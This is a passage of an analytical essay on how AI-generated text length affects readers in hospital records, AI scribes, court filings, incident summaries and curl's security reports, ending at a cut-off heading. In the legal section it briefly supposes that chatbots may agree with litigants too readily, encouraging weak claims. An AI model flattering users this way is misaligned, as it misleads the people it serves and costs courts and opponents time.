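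The researchers took the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. A model read all the notes from each admission and wrote the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The researchers then compared it with the one the patient's clinician had written.

They then lengthened the records by inserting redundant notes, and had the model write the summary again. The inserted notes were of several kinds:

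- AI summaries of the notes up to that point
- text copied from earlier notes, either from problem lists and plans or from random passages
- template text with no facts about the patient
- AI rewordings of the copied problem lists and plans, with the content unchanged

The AI summaries, copied text and template text had matching lengths and went into the same positions in each record. The reworded notes were only slightly longer. The inserted text made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. For example, if a record originally had 6,000 words, the researchers would add 2,000 words, in ten notes of about 200 words each, to make inserted text 25% of the final record.

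The copied and template text made little difference to the new summaries, even when it doubled the length of the record, but the AI summaries made the new summaries worse. The table gives results for the main model, Gemma-4-26B, with copied problem lists and plans as the comparison. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. All differences are in percentage points.

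| Inserted share of record | Word overlap: AI summaries minus copied text | Word overlap: reworded minus copied text | Length of new summary, relative to the clinician's: AI summaries minus copied text | Share of claims supported by the clinician's version: AI summaries minus copied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.35 | −0.07 | +6.1 | −1.2 |
| 25% | −0.66 | −0.07 | +13.0 | −3.7 |
| 50% | −0.93 | 0.00 | +17.2 | −3.5 |

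By elimination, the cause is the content of the AI summaries, meaning which facts they include and combine. Length alone does not explain the result, because inserting equally long copied text did not have the same effect. Nor does the style of AI prose, because AI-written rewordings scored almost the same as the text they reworded.

The effect was modest, which Liu and colleagues estimated at about half the variation between repeated runs of the same summary. When half the record was inserted text, a model judge rated the new summaries 0.37 points less accurate on a five-point scale than those from records with copied text. There was no clear difference at 10% or 25%. But the drop in word overlap was consistent. At 25%, it appeared in all seven models tested, ranging from 0.66 to 1.13 points, and it appeared again when a different model wrote the inserted notes. One model read notes it had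 written itself, and this neither improved nor worsened its results.

The last two columns suggest how the new summaries were worse. When the record contained AI summaries, the new summaries were longer and made more claims, about four more per summary at the 25% level. Most of the added claims were missing from the clinician's version, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. Some could be true details that the clinician thought unnecessary. If so, much of the problem was excess length carried from one document to the next, which is less serious than error but makes records hard to use.

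It is not yet known why the AI summaries had this effect and copied plans did not. A summary may place minor findings from old notes beside the main problems, leading the next model to treat them as important. Liu and colleagues partly asked for this kind of text by setting a length for each inserted note and telling the model to add supporting detail rather than repeat the key points. The experiment therefore does not show how long a model's notes would be without such instructions, and an AI scribe told to write three lines might do less damage.

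Other limits of the experiment also call for caution in applying the result to a hospital. The researchers added all the notes to old records in one pass, but real notes build up over days, and clinicians correct some of them. The models were open-weight and could run on local machines, and stronger models may be better at ignoring minor details. The experiment also didn't include human readers, who might welcome a good AI summary in a chaotic record.

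### Time

Most studies find that AI scribes save clinicians some time, but the amount depends heavily on the comparison. The best single source is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe for two months. Wolfe and Welsh's review also covers studies of Abridge by Afshar et al., Pearlman et al. and Morey et al.

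| Study | Product | Comparison | Change in clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Nabla | Randomised, against no scribe | 9.5% less time in notes |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | DAX Copilot | Randomised, against no scribe | No significant change (−1.7%) |
| Afshar and colleagues | Abridge | Randomised, with staggered start dates | 22 minutes a day less documentation |
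| Pearlman and colleagues | Abridge | Before and after, with 478 controls | 1.8 minutes less in notes per appointment |
| Duggan and colleagues | DAX Copilot | Before and after, no controls | 1.6 minutes less in notes per appointment |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | DAX Copilot | Visits with and without the scribe | 73 seconds less per visit on shift, 9 seconds more after it |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | Abridge | Same clinicians' notes with and without the scribe | No significant difference in editing time |
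| Morey and colleagues | Abridge | Against a human scribe | 2.5 minutes more in notes per adult patient |

The trial's small effects are partly due to low use. Physicians turned on Nabla in 29.5% of their visits and DAX Copilot in 33.5%, but the reported effects are averages over all visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits where physicians used it, their time in notes fell by about a third in those visits. This assumes that those visits were otherwise typical, which they may well not have been.

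Kashiouris and colleagues found that clinicians took about as long to revise the AI's draft as to revise their own (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes). They measured time only after a first draft existed, whether the clinician or the software had written it, so their null result doesn't cover the time a clinician spends composing a conventional note, where an AI scribe ought to help most. The result does count against the idea that a clinician can just glance at a finished draft and sign it.

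Some departments already employ people to write notes. Morey and colleagues found that emergency physicians spent 1.8 minutes in the notes for each adult patient with a human scribe, and 4.3 minutes with Abridge. A hospital that replaces human scribes with Abridge should expect its physicians to spend more time on notes, even if it saves on wages.

A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond Time Saved* pooled 14 studies and found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the studies differed widely and their methods were generally weak. A multi-site study announced in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* found the largest reductions among clinicians who used an AI scribe in more than half of their visits.

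Physicians may find their work less taxing without saving time. In the randomised trial, those assigned to DAX Copilot reported a task load 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, although their time in notes hardly changed. This was a secondary result and needs confirming, but it is plausible because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from scratch. User satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence of time savings.

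All these figures measure the writer's time. In Duggan and colleagues' study, the clinician saved about 96 seconds per appointment, but the note grew by around 170 words, which take 43 seconds to read. Once three colleagues have read the whole note, the added reading time exceeds the time saved. Most colleagues will not read all of it, so the added length probably leads to some lost time and some missed text, in unknown proportions.

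Saving time can also lead to more documents. Wolfe and Welsh describe a study of 1,565 physicians in which those who adopted a scribe saw 0.8 more patients a week than those who did not. The extra visits help patients waiting for an appointment, and they slightly increase the number of notes for others to read.

### Quality

The most critical comparison of AI and human notes appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the recordings to human clinicians and 11 AI scribes from undisclosed makers. Raters who did not know which notes were which scored them with a modified Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports 18 human note takers, 30 raters and a maximum score of 50.

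Human notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The difference was largest for a patient with back pain in a noisy room, where humans averaged 43.8 and the AI scribes 20.3. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 for a chest pain visit in which both people wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a nurse's visit with a heart failure patient. The differences were not statistically significant in the other two cases, which involved accented speech.

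AI notes scored lower than clinicians' notes on all ten qualities assessed, presumably including succinctness, which is an item in the standard PDQI-9. They did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, as UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) also emphasises. Omissions seem to have been a bigger problem for these scribes than padding, and shortening the notes would not have fixed that.

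A smaller evaluation, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found almost the reverse. It compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe for the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' notes on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and organisation (4.67 against 3.89), the qualities where the *Annals* study found AI weakest. They scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

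Differences in how the human notes were written probably explain much of this disagreement. In the *Annals* study, people wrote from a recording for an evaluation, while the clinicians in the smaller study were presumably writing their usual notes in a working clinic. An AI scribe may well be more thorough than a busy clinician but less thorough than a careful one who can check a recording. Difficult audio probably matters too, since four of the five simulated visits had accented speech, masks or background noise, but it cannot be the whole explanation because human notes also scored higher in the fifth, the heart failure visit. Eighteen pairs are too few to say much about any one quality.

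For a hospital, the comparison with busy clinicians is usually more relevant. But the *Annals* researchers scored raw drafts, which clinicians are supposed to edit before adding them to the record. The quality of the final note depends on how carefully clinicians check the draft, which neither comparison measured.

Raters' views of length also depend on their profession. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 18 physicians rated the AI notes 4.7 out of 5 for succinctness and 12 psychologists rated them 3.7, though the two groups' overall quality scores were identical. The size of that gap is uncertain because the groups were small. Still, an average succinctness score could easily hide one profession's annoyance with the length of the notes.

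### Patient harm

There is little direct evidence on harm. In the randomised trial, physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. They reported one mild adverse event and said they saw clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". If none of those visits led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000, by the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet occurred. That limit assumes that physicians noticed and reported every case. They would have little chance of noticing harm from length, because a colleague who overlooks a drug allergy in a long note months later is unlikely to trace the mistake to the software that drafted the note.

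Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows one way that harm could start. A clinician might mention a cancer's return only because the patient keeps asking about it, and note that it is unlikely, but a model could treat it as a diagnosis under active consideration. To imitate such errors, the researchers had a model add an unconfirmed diagnosis to one passage in each record, as something not yet excluded. They then checked whether the diagnosis appeared in another model's summary of the whole record.

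The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the hedge that the condition was possible rather than confirmed. The two models that summarized the original records most accurately also repeated the added diagnoses most often, perhaps because they were better at picking up details.

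Longer additions seemed more likely to reappear in the summary. About 14% of additions with seven to twelve words did, compared with 6.6% of those with six or fewer. The groups were small, and the researchers treat this finding as suggestive. If it holds, a model that writes a full sentence about a remote possibility, where a clinician would write a few words or nothing, makes that possibility more likely to be carried into later documents.

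A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that the record did not support 14 of the added diagnoses. Seven of these had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had picked equal numbers of cases where the diagnosis had and had not reached the summary, so seven of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens. No patients were treated on the basis of these summaries. But the summaries' overall quality scores barely changed when the false possibilities were added, so a hospital that tracks only average note quality would probably not notice them.

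## Legal briefs and court filings

A clinician can skim a long note at some risk, but judges and opposing lawyers have less freedom to skip text because an unanswered argument can decide a case.

### Who pays for a long filing

A US federal lawsuit begins with the plaintiff's complaint, and the defendant generally admits any factual allegation it does not deny, so even an allegation that hardly matters needs an answer. If a chatbot expands a complaint from 40 numbered allegations to 100, and the defendant's lawyer needs five minutes to check each one with the client, the lawyer spends five extra hours on allegations that took the plaintiff almost no effort to add.

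Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, warn businesses that AI lets opportunistic claimants send more filings, and more polished ones, which raises defence costs even when the claims have no factual or legal support. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a man who sued over the rights to single-character web addresses such as a.com. According to the article, he filed duplicative motions and kept submitting fake citations after apologising for AI-generated errors. He is now appealing the dismissal of his case and a $66,000 award of lawyers' fees.

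A fee award can repay an opponent, but it can't restore the court's time. Clerks help with the reading, but judges can't stop at the first mistake when the writer has no lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that federal judges must read such filings charitably and often overlook technical defects. Only Congress can add federal judgeships.

### Word limits on appeal

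Federal appeals courts limit the length of lawyers' filings. The main limits are in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 32. Form of Briefs, Appendices, and Other Papers*, which reproduces the rule on briefs, and the Seventh Circuit's *Changes to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2016), which covers both briefs and other documents.

| Document | Word limit | Reading time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
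| Main brief for either side | 13,000 | 55 minutes |
| Reply brief | 6,500 | 27 minutes |
| Main brief of a party that is both defending and bringing an appeal | 15,300 | 64 minutes |
| Motion, or response to a motion | 5,200 | 22 minutes |
| Petition for rehearing | 3,900 | 16 minutes |

Footnotes, headings and quotations count towards the limit, but the tables of contents and citations do not. An ordinary appeal can involve 32,500 words of briefs, which take a judge about 2 hours 17 minutes to read once. Three judges usually hear an appeal, so they spend nearly seven hours in total. Duane Morris' *A Few Words About Word Limits* puts the maximum at 47,800 words when both sides appeal.

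The limit for a main brief was 14,000 words until December 2016. Colloton (2015), in *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, explains why the committee he chaired wanted to reduce it. The limit was 50 pages until 1998, when rule-makers switched to words, partly because software let lawyers squeeze up to 40% more text into the same number of pages. But they based the conversion on printed Supreme Court briefs, which fit more words on a page than ordinary briefs. At a more typical 260 words a page, 50 pages come to 13,000 words.

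Judges also said that briefs were too long, regardless of the history. Supporters of the cut argued that a tighter limit would make lawyers drop extraneous facts and weak arguments. Many appellate lawyers objected that complex cases need 14,000 words. They also noted that a party loses the right to raise an issue if its brief doesn't argue it adequately, so a client can lose the case because of an omission.

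The lawyers also objected that a cap does nothing about padding in a simple appeal, and the committee's own data support this. In the Eighth Circuit, about 77% of briefs in argued cases were already no longer than 12,500 words. A brief that needs 5,000 words and runs to 12,000 complies with the rule. Appeal courts may raise the federal limits by local rule, but they may not reject a brief for length if it is within those limits.

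### More cases, and more activity in each

These limits do not apply to complaints in the trial courts, where Shah and Levy looked for the effects of AI. They analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, and 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing in a case.

Self-represented ("pro se") cases made up about 11% of the total for nearly two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The yearly number rose from an average of 23,210 before 2023 to 41,490, almost entirely because more plaintiffs represented themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) lists 29,323 cases for 2026 as of May.

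Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in self-representation. The pattern does fit that explanation, since self-representation grew most in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in others, such as patents and product liability.

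By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than they did before capable chatbots were available. Most of the increase came from growth in the number of cases. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that each court had about 87% more of these cases. Entries per case also rose when lawyers represented the parties, from 18.2 to 22.5.

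A docket entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a 40-page motion, so none of these figures shows whether documents got longer. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts are worried about the length and complexity of AI-generated filings as well as their number. Shah and Levy did not measure length. Cohen-Sasson (2026) had the text of 12,842 complaints from self-represented litigants but did not report their length in *The New Pro Se*. An obvious next step would be to count the words in those complaints and compare complaints of the same type from before and after 2022.

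Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in other complaints from the same period. In a 5,000-word complaint, that is 30 citations instead of 22. The extra citations add to reading time because a clerk has to look up each one and, if a chatbot supplied it, make sure the case exists.

### How reliable the detection of AI text is

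Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector from Pangram Labs on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

The older complaints are a good test for false alarms because hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. With one false alarm in 800, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, far too low to explain the rise. This assumes that people still write as they did in 2019. If they have picked up phrases from chatbots, false alarms could now be more common. The detector could also miss heavily edited AI text, which would make 18% too low.

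The figure rests on 36 flagged complaints out of 200, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 24%. It also includes complaints by lawyers, who are over-represented in the public archive that Shah and Levy used. If people without lawyers use AI more, the share of their complaints containing AI text is higher than the figure suggests. A flag means only that the detector found some AI text, which might be one paragraph or the whole document. Pangram gave the researchers access to its detector, but the older complaints provide a check that doesn't depend on the company's claims.

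Cohen-Sasson's method is cruder but easier to inspect. It scores a complaint on how little its sentences vary in length, how often it uses words typical of AI prose, and how varied its vocabulary is. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored above the threshold, so some of the flagged complaints must have been written without AI. After subtracting that earlier rate, Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints written without a court's standard form show signs of AI drafting. The quarterly rate closely followed the growth in ChatGPT's users, which supports the estimate, although many other things also grew over those three years.

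### Whether AI-drafted complaints fail more often

Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among cases resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before capable chatbots arrived and 63% afterward. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Cases took as long to finish as they had before the pandemic.

Cohen-Sasson's results look worse for AI. Among closed civil rights and "other statutory" cases in which the plaintiff wrote freely, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI text and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also ended more often before the defendant had formally answered (47.8% versus 39.0%). Plaintiffs won 6.4% of judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the rest, but the flagged group had only 47 clear judgments, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

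The two studies are compatible. Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after chatbots, while Cohen-Sasson compared recent complaints with each other. Flagged complaints were about 18% of Cohen-Sasson's finished cases. A dismissal rate 7.5 points higher in 18% of cases would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's data.

Part of the 7.5-point gap may also come from timing. AI drafting became more common every year, so flagged complaints are newer on average and their cases have had less time to finish. Cases that finish quickly are often dismissals, while slower ones that might settle or reach judgment are still pending. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases are a problem for the results. To address this problem, Shah and Levy include only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end. The same restriction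 would be a useful check on Cohen-Sasson's gap.

Even if the gap is real, AI may not have made any individual complaint worse. People may use chatbots to file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, perhaps because the chatbot agreed with them too readily. Flagged complaints also came more often from apparent first-time filers (79.4% against 70.2%), who may know less about what a court needs. The finding still counts against the hope that polished, citation-heavy prose will make a weak claim succeed.

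### What courts can do about it

Judges are taking drastic measures to cope with the volume of filings, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*. Shah and Levy say that most federal trial courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Such a rule may discourage invented citations, but it doesn't shorten filings or apply to people without lawyers.

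Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main trial judges, or letting judges use AI themselves. Cohen-Sasson favours staff training and better sorting of incoming cases, and opposes banning people without lawyers from using AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. These proposals would help courts handle more cases, but a judge would still have to deal with a 60-page complaint that needed only 15 pages. A word limit on complaints would address excess length more directly, though it could hurt people who can't tell which of their facts matter.

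### The value of easier filing

Some of the new filings come from people with good claims who could not previously have brought them. Shah and Levy describe immigration applicants who had waited years for a decision and sued in Vermont to make the government act, and they consider these cases legitimate. One online guide told applicants to draft the petition with Microsoft's Copilot and then pay a lawyer $150 to review it. Self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024.

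Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard has value even for people who lose, and that more people can win if filings rise while the success rate stays the same. In Shah and Levy's figures, settlements reached within 180 days similarly rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. That is about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

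Whether that is a good trade depends partly on why defendants settled. Some presumably owed the money, and others may have paid because answering the complaint would have cost more than settling. Mohamed and Curran's warning is about the second group, though they also accept that AI can improve access to justice.

AI may also make individual filings easier to read. A judge could well prefer 25 organised pages to the 20 confused ones that someone with no legal training might otherwise submit. The fair comparison for an AI-drafted complaint is with what the same person would have written alone, which is often much worse than a lawyer's draft.

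### Longer briefs and success on appeal

Judges often tell lawyers that long briefs lose, but in *"Too Many Notes"?*, Sisk and Heise (2015) report nearly the opposite. They quote one such judge, Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, who wrote that judges who see a lot of words immediately think "LOSER, LOSER."

One study examined 816 votes by individual judges in a random sample of civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 2010 to 2013, all with lawyers on both sides. When a judge voted to overturn at least part of the lower court's decision, the appealing party's brief averaged 10,355 words, compared with 8,776 when the judge voted to uphold it. The link remained after adjusting for the type of case, the lawyers' experience, and whether the court heard oral argument. There was no clear link between votes and the length of the brief defending the decision.

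The success rate was 34% overall, nearly 55% for briefs of 10,001 to 11,000 words, and around 45% for those of 12,001 to 14,000, so it did not rise steadily with length. All the briefs of 3,000 words or fewer lost, but there were only 39 observations in that group, or about 13 appeals if each observation is one vote on a three-judge panel.

The main result has the same problem, because three judges who read the same brief in the same case usually vote together. The 816 votes therefore contain much less information than votes in 816 separate appeals would. Sisk and Heise adjusted for the same judge appearing repeatedly, but not for several votes on one brief, so the evidence is probably weaker than their significance tests suggest. In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, a later study of three appeal courts, Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020) also found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive,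 and they called their evidence for long briefs by the appealing side "provocative".

The link between length and winning appeals is unlikely to be mainly causal. Sisk and Heise themselves call it "absurd" to think that length directly wins appeals. They suggest that complicated cases give a lower court more chances to make a mistake and take more words to explain. A strong case could also lead to both a longer brief and a win, since a lawyer with three good arguments has more to write than a lawyer with none. Their adjustments only partly account for complexity and strength, because whether a court heard oral argument is a rough guide to either.

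The 2016 rule change offers a better test. Some courts could have kept the 14,000-word limit while others moved to 13,000. If length itself helps, appeals that would have used the full allowance should have become less successful in courts that cut the limit than in courts that kept it. A 1,000-word cut may be too small to have a visible effect, but the comparison would not depend on which lawyers chose to write more.

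Even if these studies showed that longer briefs caused better outcomes, that would be weak evidence about the effect of padding. The lawyers wrote under a word limit, and many of their extra words presumably added to the argument. A model that restates an argument for another 3,000 words adds 13 minutes of reading without giving the judge a new reason to overturn the decision.

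## Incident reports and vulnerability reports

Technical teams write three main kinds of document about failures and flaws, and the right length for each depends on who reads it and when. For example, a support manager whose company's website has just failed may have under a minute to read a message about it.

| Document | Main readers | When they need it | What they use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
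| Update during an incident | Managers, support staff, other engineers | Within minutes | Deciding what to do until the next update |
| Full account afterwards | Engineers, auditors, lawyers | Days or weeks later | Working out what went wrong and what to change |
| Report of a software flaw | The software's maintainers | Before attackers find the flaw | Deciding whether the flaw is real and serious, then fixing it |

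An update during an incident should usually be a few sentences long, while a full account written afterwards can reasonably run to many pages. Suppose engineers spend 40 minutes on a wrong theory. If an update mentions the theory, someone may check it again. The full account should include it, because those 40 minutes prolonged the failure and might be avoidable next time.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* that analysts write down hypotheses as they work, so the incident record can contain contradictory or outdated statements. A model drafting an update could easily include one of these.

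A flaw report needs a short opening that lets a maintainer decide whether to look further, and enough evidence to support a fix. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, maintainers ask for the affected version, a description of the problem, any special conditions, and a "reproducer" that triggers the fault. A reproducer can be long without adding much reading time, because the maintainer can run it.

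### A padded update

The invented update below is for support staff at an online shop. The first column has 60 words and the second has 195.

| Short update | Padded update | What the reader does as a result |
|---|---|---|
| | We are writing to provide an update on an ongoing incident affecting our payment systems, which our monitoring detected earlier today. | Nothing |
| Card payments have been failing for about 30% of UK customers since 14:05. | Starting at approximately 14:05, a subset of customers, estimated at around 30% of those located in the UK, began to experience failures when attempting to pay by card. | Recognises which callers have this problem |
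| | Reliable payments are central to our customers' experience, and we are treating this incident with the highest priority. | Nothing |
| Tell callers not to retry, because we have charged some people twice. | Because our systems have charged some customers more than once, we would advise callers to avoid making any further payment attempts at this time. | Stops callers from paying twice |
| PayPal still works. | At present, PayPal continues to function normally as an alternative payment method. | Offers PayPal |
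| Do not issue refunds, as the bank will reverse duplicate charges tonight. | We ask staff to refrain from issuing refunds at this stage, since we expect the bank to reverse duplicate charges tonight. | Holds back refunds |
| | Engineers considered several possible causes, including a network fault and an expired certificate, before turning to the 14:00 software update. | Nothing |
| Engineers are undoing the 14:00 software update and expect a fix by 14:50. | They are now in the process of undoing that update and anticipate that service will return to normal by approximately 14:50. | Tells callers when to try again |
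| The next update will come at 14:45. | We will continue to monitor the situation closely and will share a further update at 14:45. | Knows when to check back |
| | We apologise for any inconvenience and thank everyone for their patience and hard work. | Nothing |

At average reading speed, the short version takes 15 seconds and the padded one takes 49. Of the 135 extra words, 73 are in the four sentences that contain nothing support staff can act on. The other 62 come from wordier phrasing of the same facts, so deleting those four sentences would remove only a little over half of the excess.

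The first instruction comes after 13 words in the short version and after 67 in the padded one, a delay of about 14 seconds. Moving the instructions to the top would remove most of that delay without shortening the text.

The sentence about possible causes belongs in the full account, and an engineer about to renew the certificate might also want it in the update.

### Google's experiments with incident summaries

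Google (2024) described how its security teams developed a prompt for summarising incidents. The first version produced summaries that were too long for executives, yet left out important facts such as the incident's impact. In the second, they told the model to be concise and explained what a good summary contains, but the results were still not reliably brief or accurate. The third version, which added two summaries written by people as examples, worked much better.

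Security staff then compared 50 summaries from the final prompt with 50 written by people, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's summaries 10% higher. In a sample of 300 summaries, drafting took 51% less time with the model. Longer updates to executives took 53% less time to draft.

The model fabricated most of the summary when the incident record was very short, so Google had people write the summary whenever the record had fewer than 200 tokens. This limitation matters for live updates because the record is shortest at the start of an incident, when people are most anxious for news.

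Kramer and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Google, later ran a more demanding test. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old, summarise 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. The incidents covered malware, phishing, exposed passwords and keys, cloud intrusions and secret cryptocurrency mining. The prompt asked for two or three sentences and no technical words.

Fifteen analysts read the incident records and chose between the model's summary and the original human one. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. The table shows the share of comparisons in which they gave each reason.

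| Quality | AI summary was worse | AI summary was better |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 4% |
| Completeness | 35% | 41% |
| Concision | 17% | 11% |
| Readability | 2% | 14% |

Some complaints were about wordiness, but many more were about factual errors. The median AI draft had 349 characters and the median human summary 264, a difference of about 14 words or four seconds of reading. One analyst objected to the phrase "which was detected by our security systems", since there would have been no investigation without a detection.

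The same prompt also produced summaries with different faults for different kinds of incident. Analysts found AI summaries incomplete in 62% of the malware comparisons and criticised their concision in only 2%. For cryptocurrency mining, the figures were 26% and 30%. Two or three sentences may be too few for a complicated malware case and more than enough for a routine one. The ban on technical words could also explain some of the missing malware details, but a single length limit for all incidents still looks like a mistake.

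These results are less favourable than those from 2024, although both prompts included examples of good summaries. This may be because Kramer and colleagues' analysts read the incident record before judging. A rater who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice an omission or a plausible error, and Google did not report whether its earlier raters read the record.

Kramer and colleagues also had analysts edit 75 AI drafts and write 67 summaries from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts probably spent much of that time learning about an unfamiliar incident, which would hide some of any time saved by editing. Analysts corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts. They cut some padding and added missing details, so the median length barely changed.

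Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts 77% of the time. This is encouraging, but analysts had written the originals during their normal work, while the edited drafts came from an experiment with a written list of what a good summary contains. A comparison with the 67 summaries written from scratch would have been fairer. The edited drafts were also about 30% longer than the originals, so length bias may have helped them.

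Security staff judged the summaries in both studies. Neither study measured whether shorter summaries helped executives or support teams understand incidents sooner or make better decisions.

### False reports and the time they take

The curl project's experience shows what happens when almost none of the work a report creates falls on its writer. Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can send its maintainers a report claiming a security flaw. The evidence is testimony, mostly from Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it.

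In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About 5% of the reports received by early July 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Some members had only three hours a week for curl.

Most of that time cannot have been spent reading. If a report has 2,000 words, which is a guess, three people need a total of 25 minutes to read it, out of at least 90 minutes of work. In the longest case, reading takes about 5% of the time. They presumably spend the rest checking whether the claim is true, discussing it and replying.

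Length does more damage when the details make a false claim look credible. The Linux news site LWN describes a May 2025 report of a supposed flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic. The report included a proof of concept, setup instructions and output from a debugging tool, but the function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, admitted he had wasted "far too much time" on it. A three-sentence report naming the same function would have been easier to dismiss.

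Stenberg considered dropping the project's bug bounty to reduce the incentive to submit bad reports. The bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The project ended it on 1 February 2026.

### True reports that are still too long

Maintainers' views of AI-assisted reports changed quickly. In May 2025, Stenberg wrote in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that curl had received no valid security reports made with AI help. Later that year, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems found with AI tools. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg calling the findings "truly awesome" after making 22 fixes.

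By spring 2026 false reports were no longer the main problem. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that around 15 to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, three times the share in mid-2025. Ending the bounty may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to know how much ending it helped.

The reports stayed long. In October, Stenberg (2026) described them in *ignore the slop* as "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". They ran to hundreds of lines and were often repetitive. Stenberg no longer calls them slop, because that word implies that the content is bad.

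A batch of reports in November separates length from falsity most clearly. OSS-Scanner, a service from Anthropic that searches open-source software for flaws, sent curl 45 reports of possible vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

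Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem. But Stenberg found the reports excessively long, even when the problem was simple, and thought human reporters were still much better at keeping reports short. The service exaggerated the importance of many findings, although curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

Maintainers may find it harder to avoid reading a long report when it is true. They can stop reading a false one on discovering that a function does not exist, but they have to understand a real flaw before fixing it. Some of Anthropic's suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves. In his slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg puts the time per issue at hours to days and notes that better reports take longer.

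Stenberg did not publish word counts or time how long people spent reading. Researchers could now measure some of this, because curl handles most new reports in public. They could count the words in each report and check whether simple bugs get descriptions as long as those of serious flaws. They could also time maintainers on long and short reports of the same flaw to see how much time the extra words add.

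It is also unclear how much of the length comes from preference training, because a scanning tool's reports have to persuade sceptical strangers, which is some reason to include more evidence anyway.

### Too many reports

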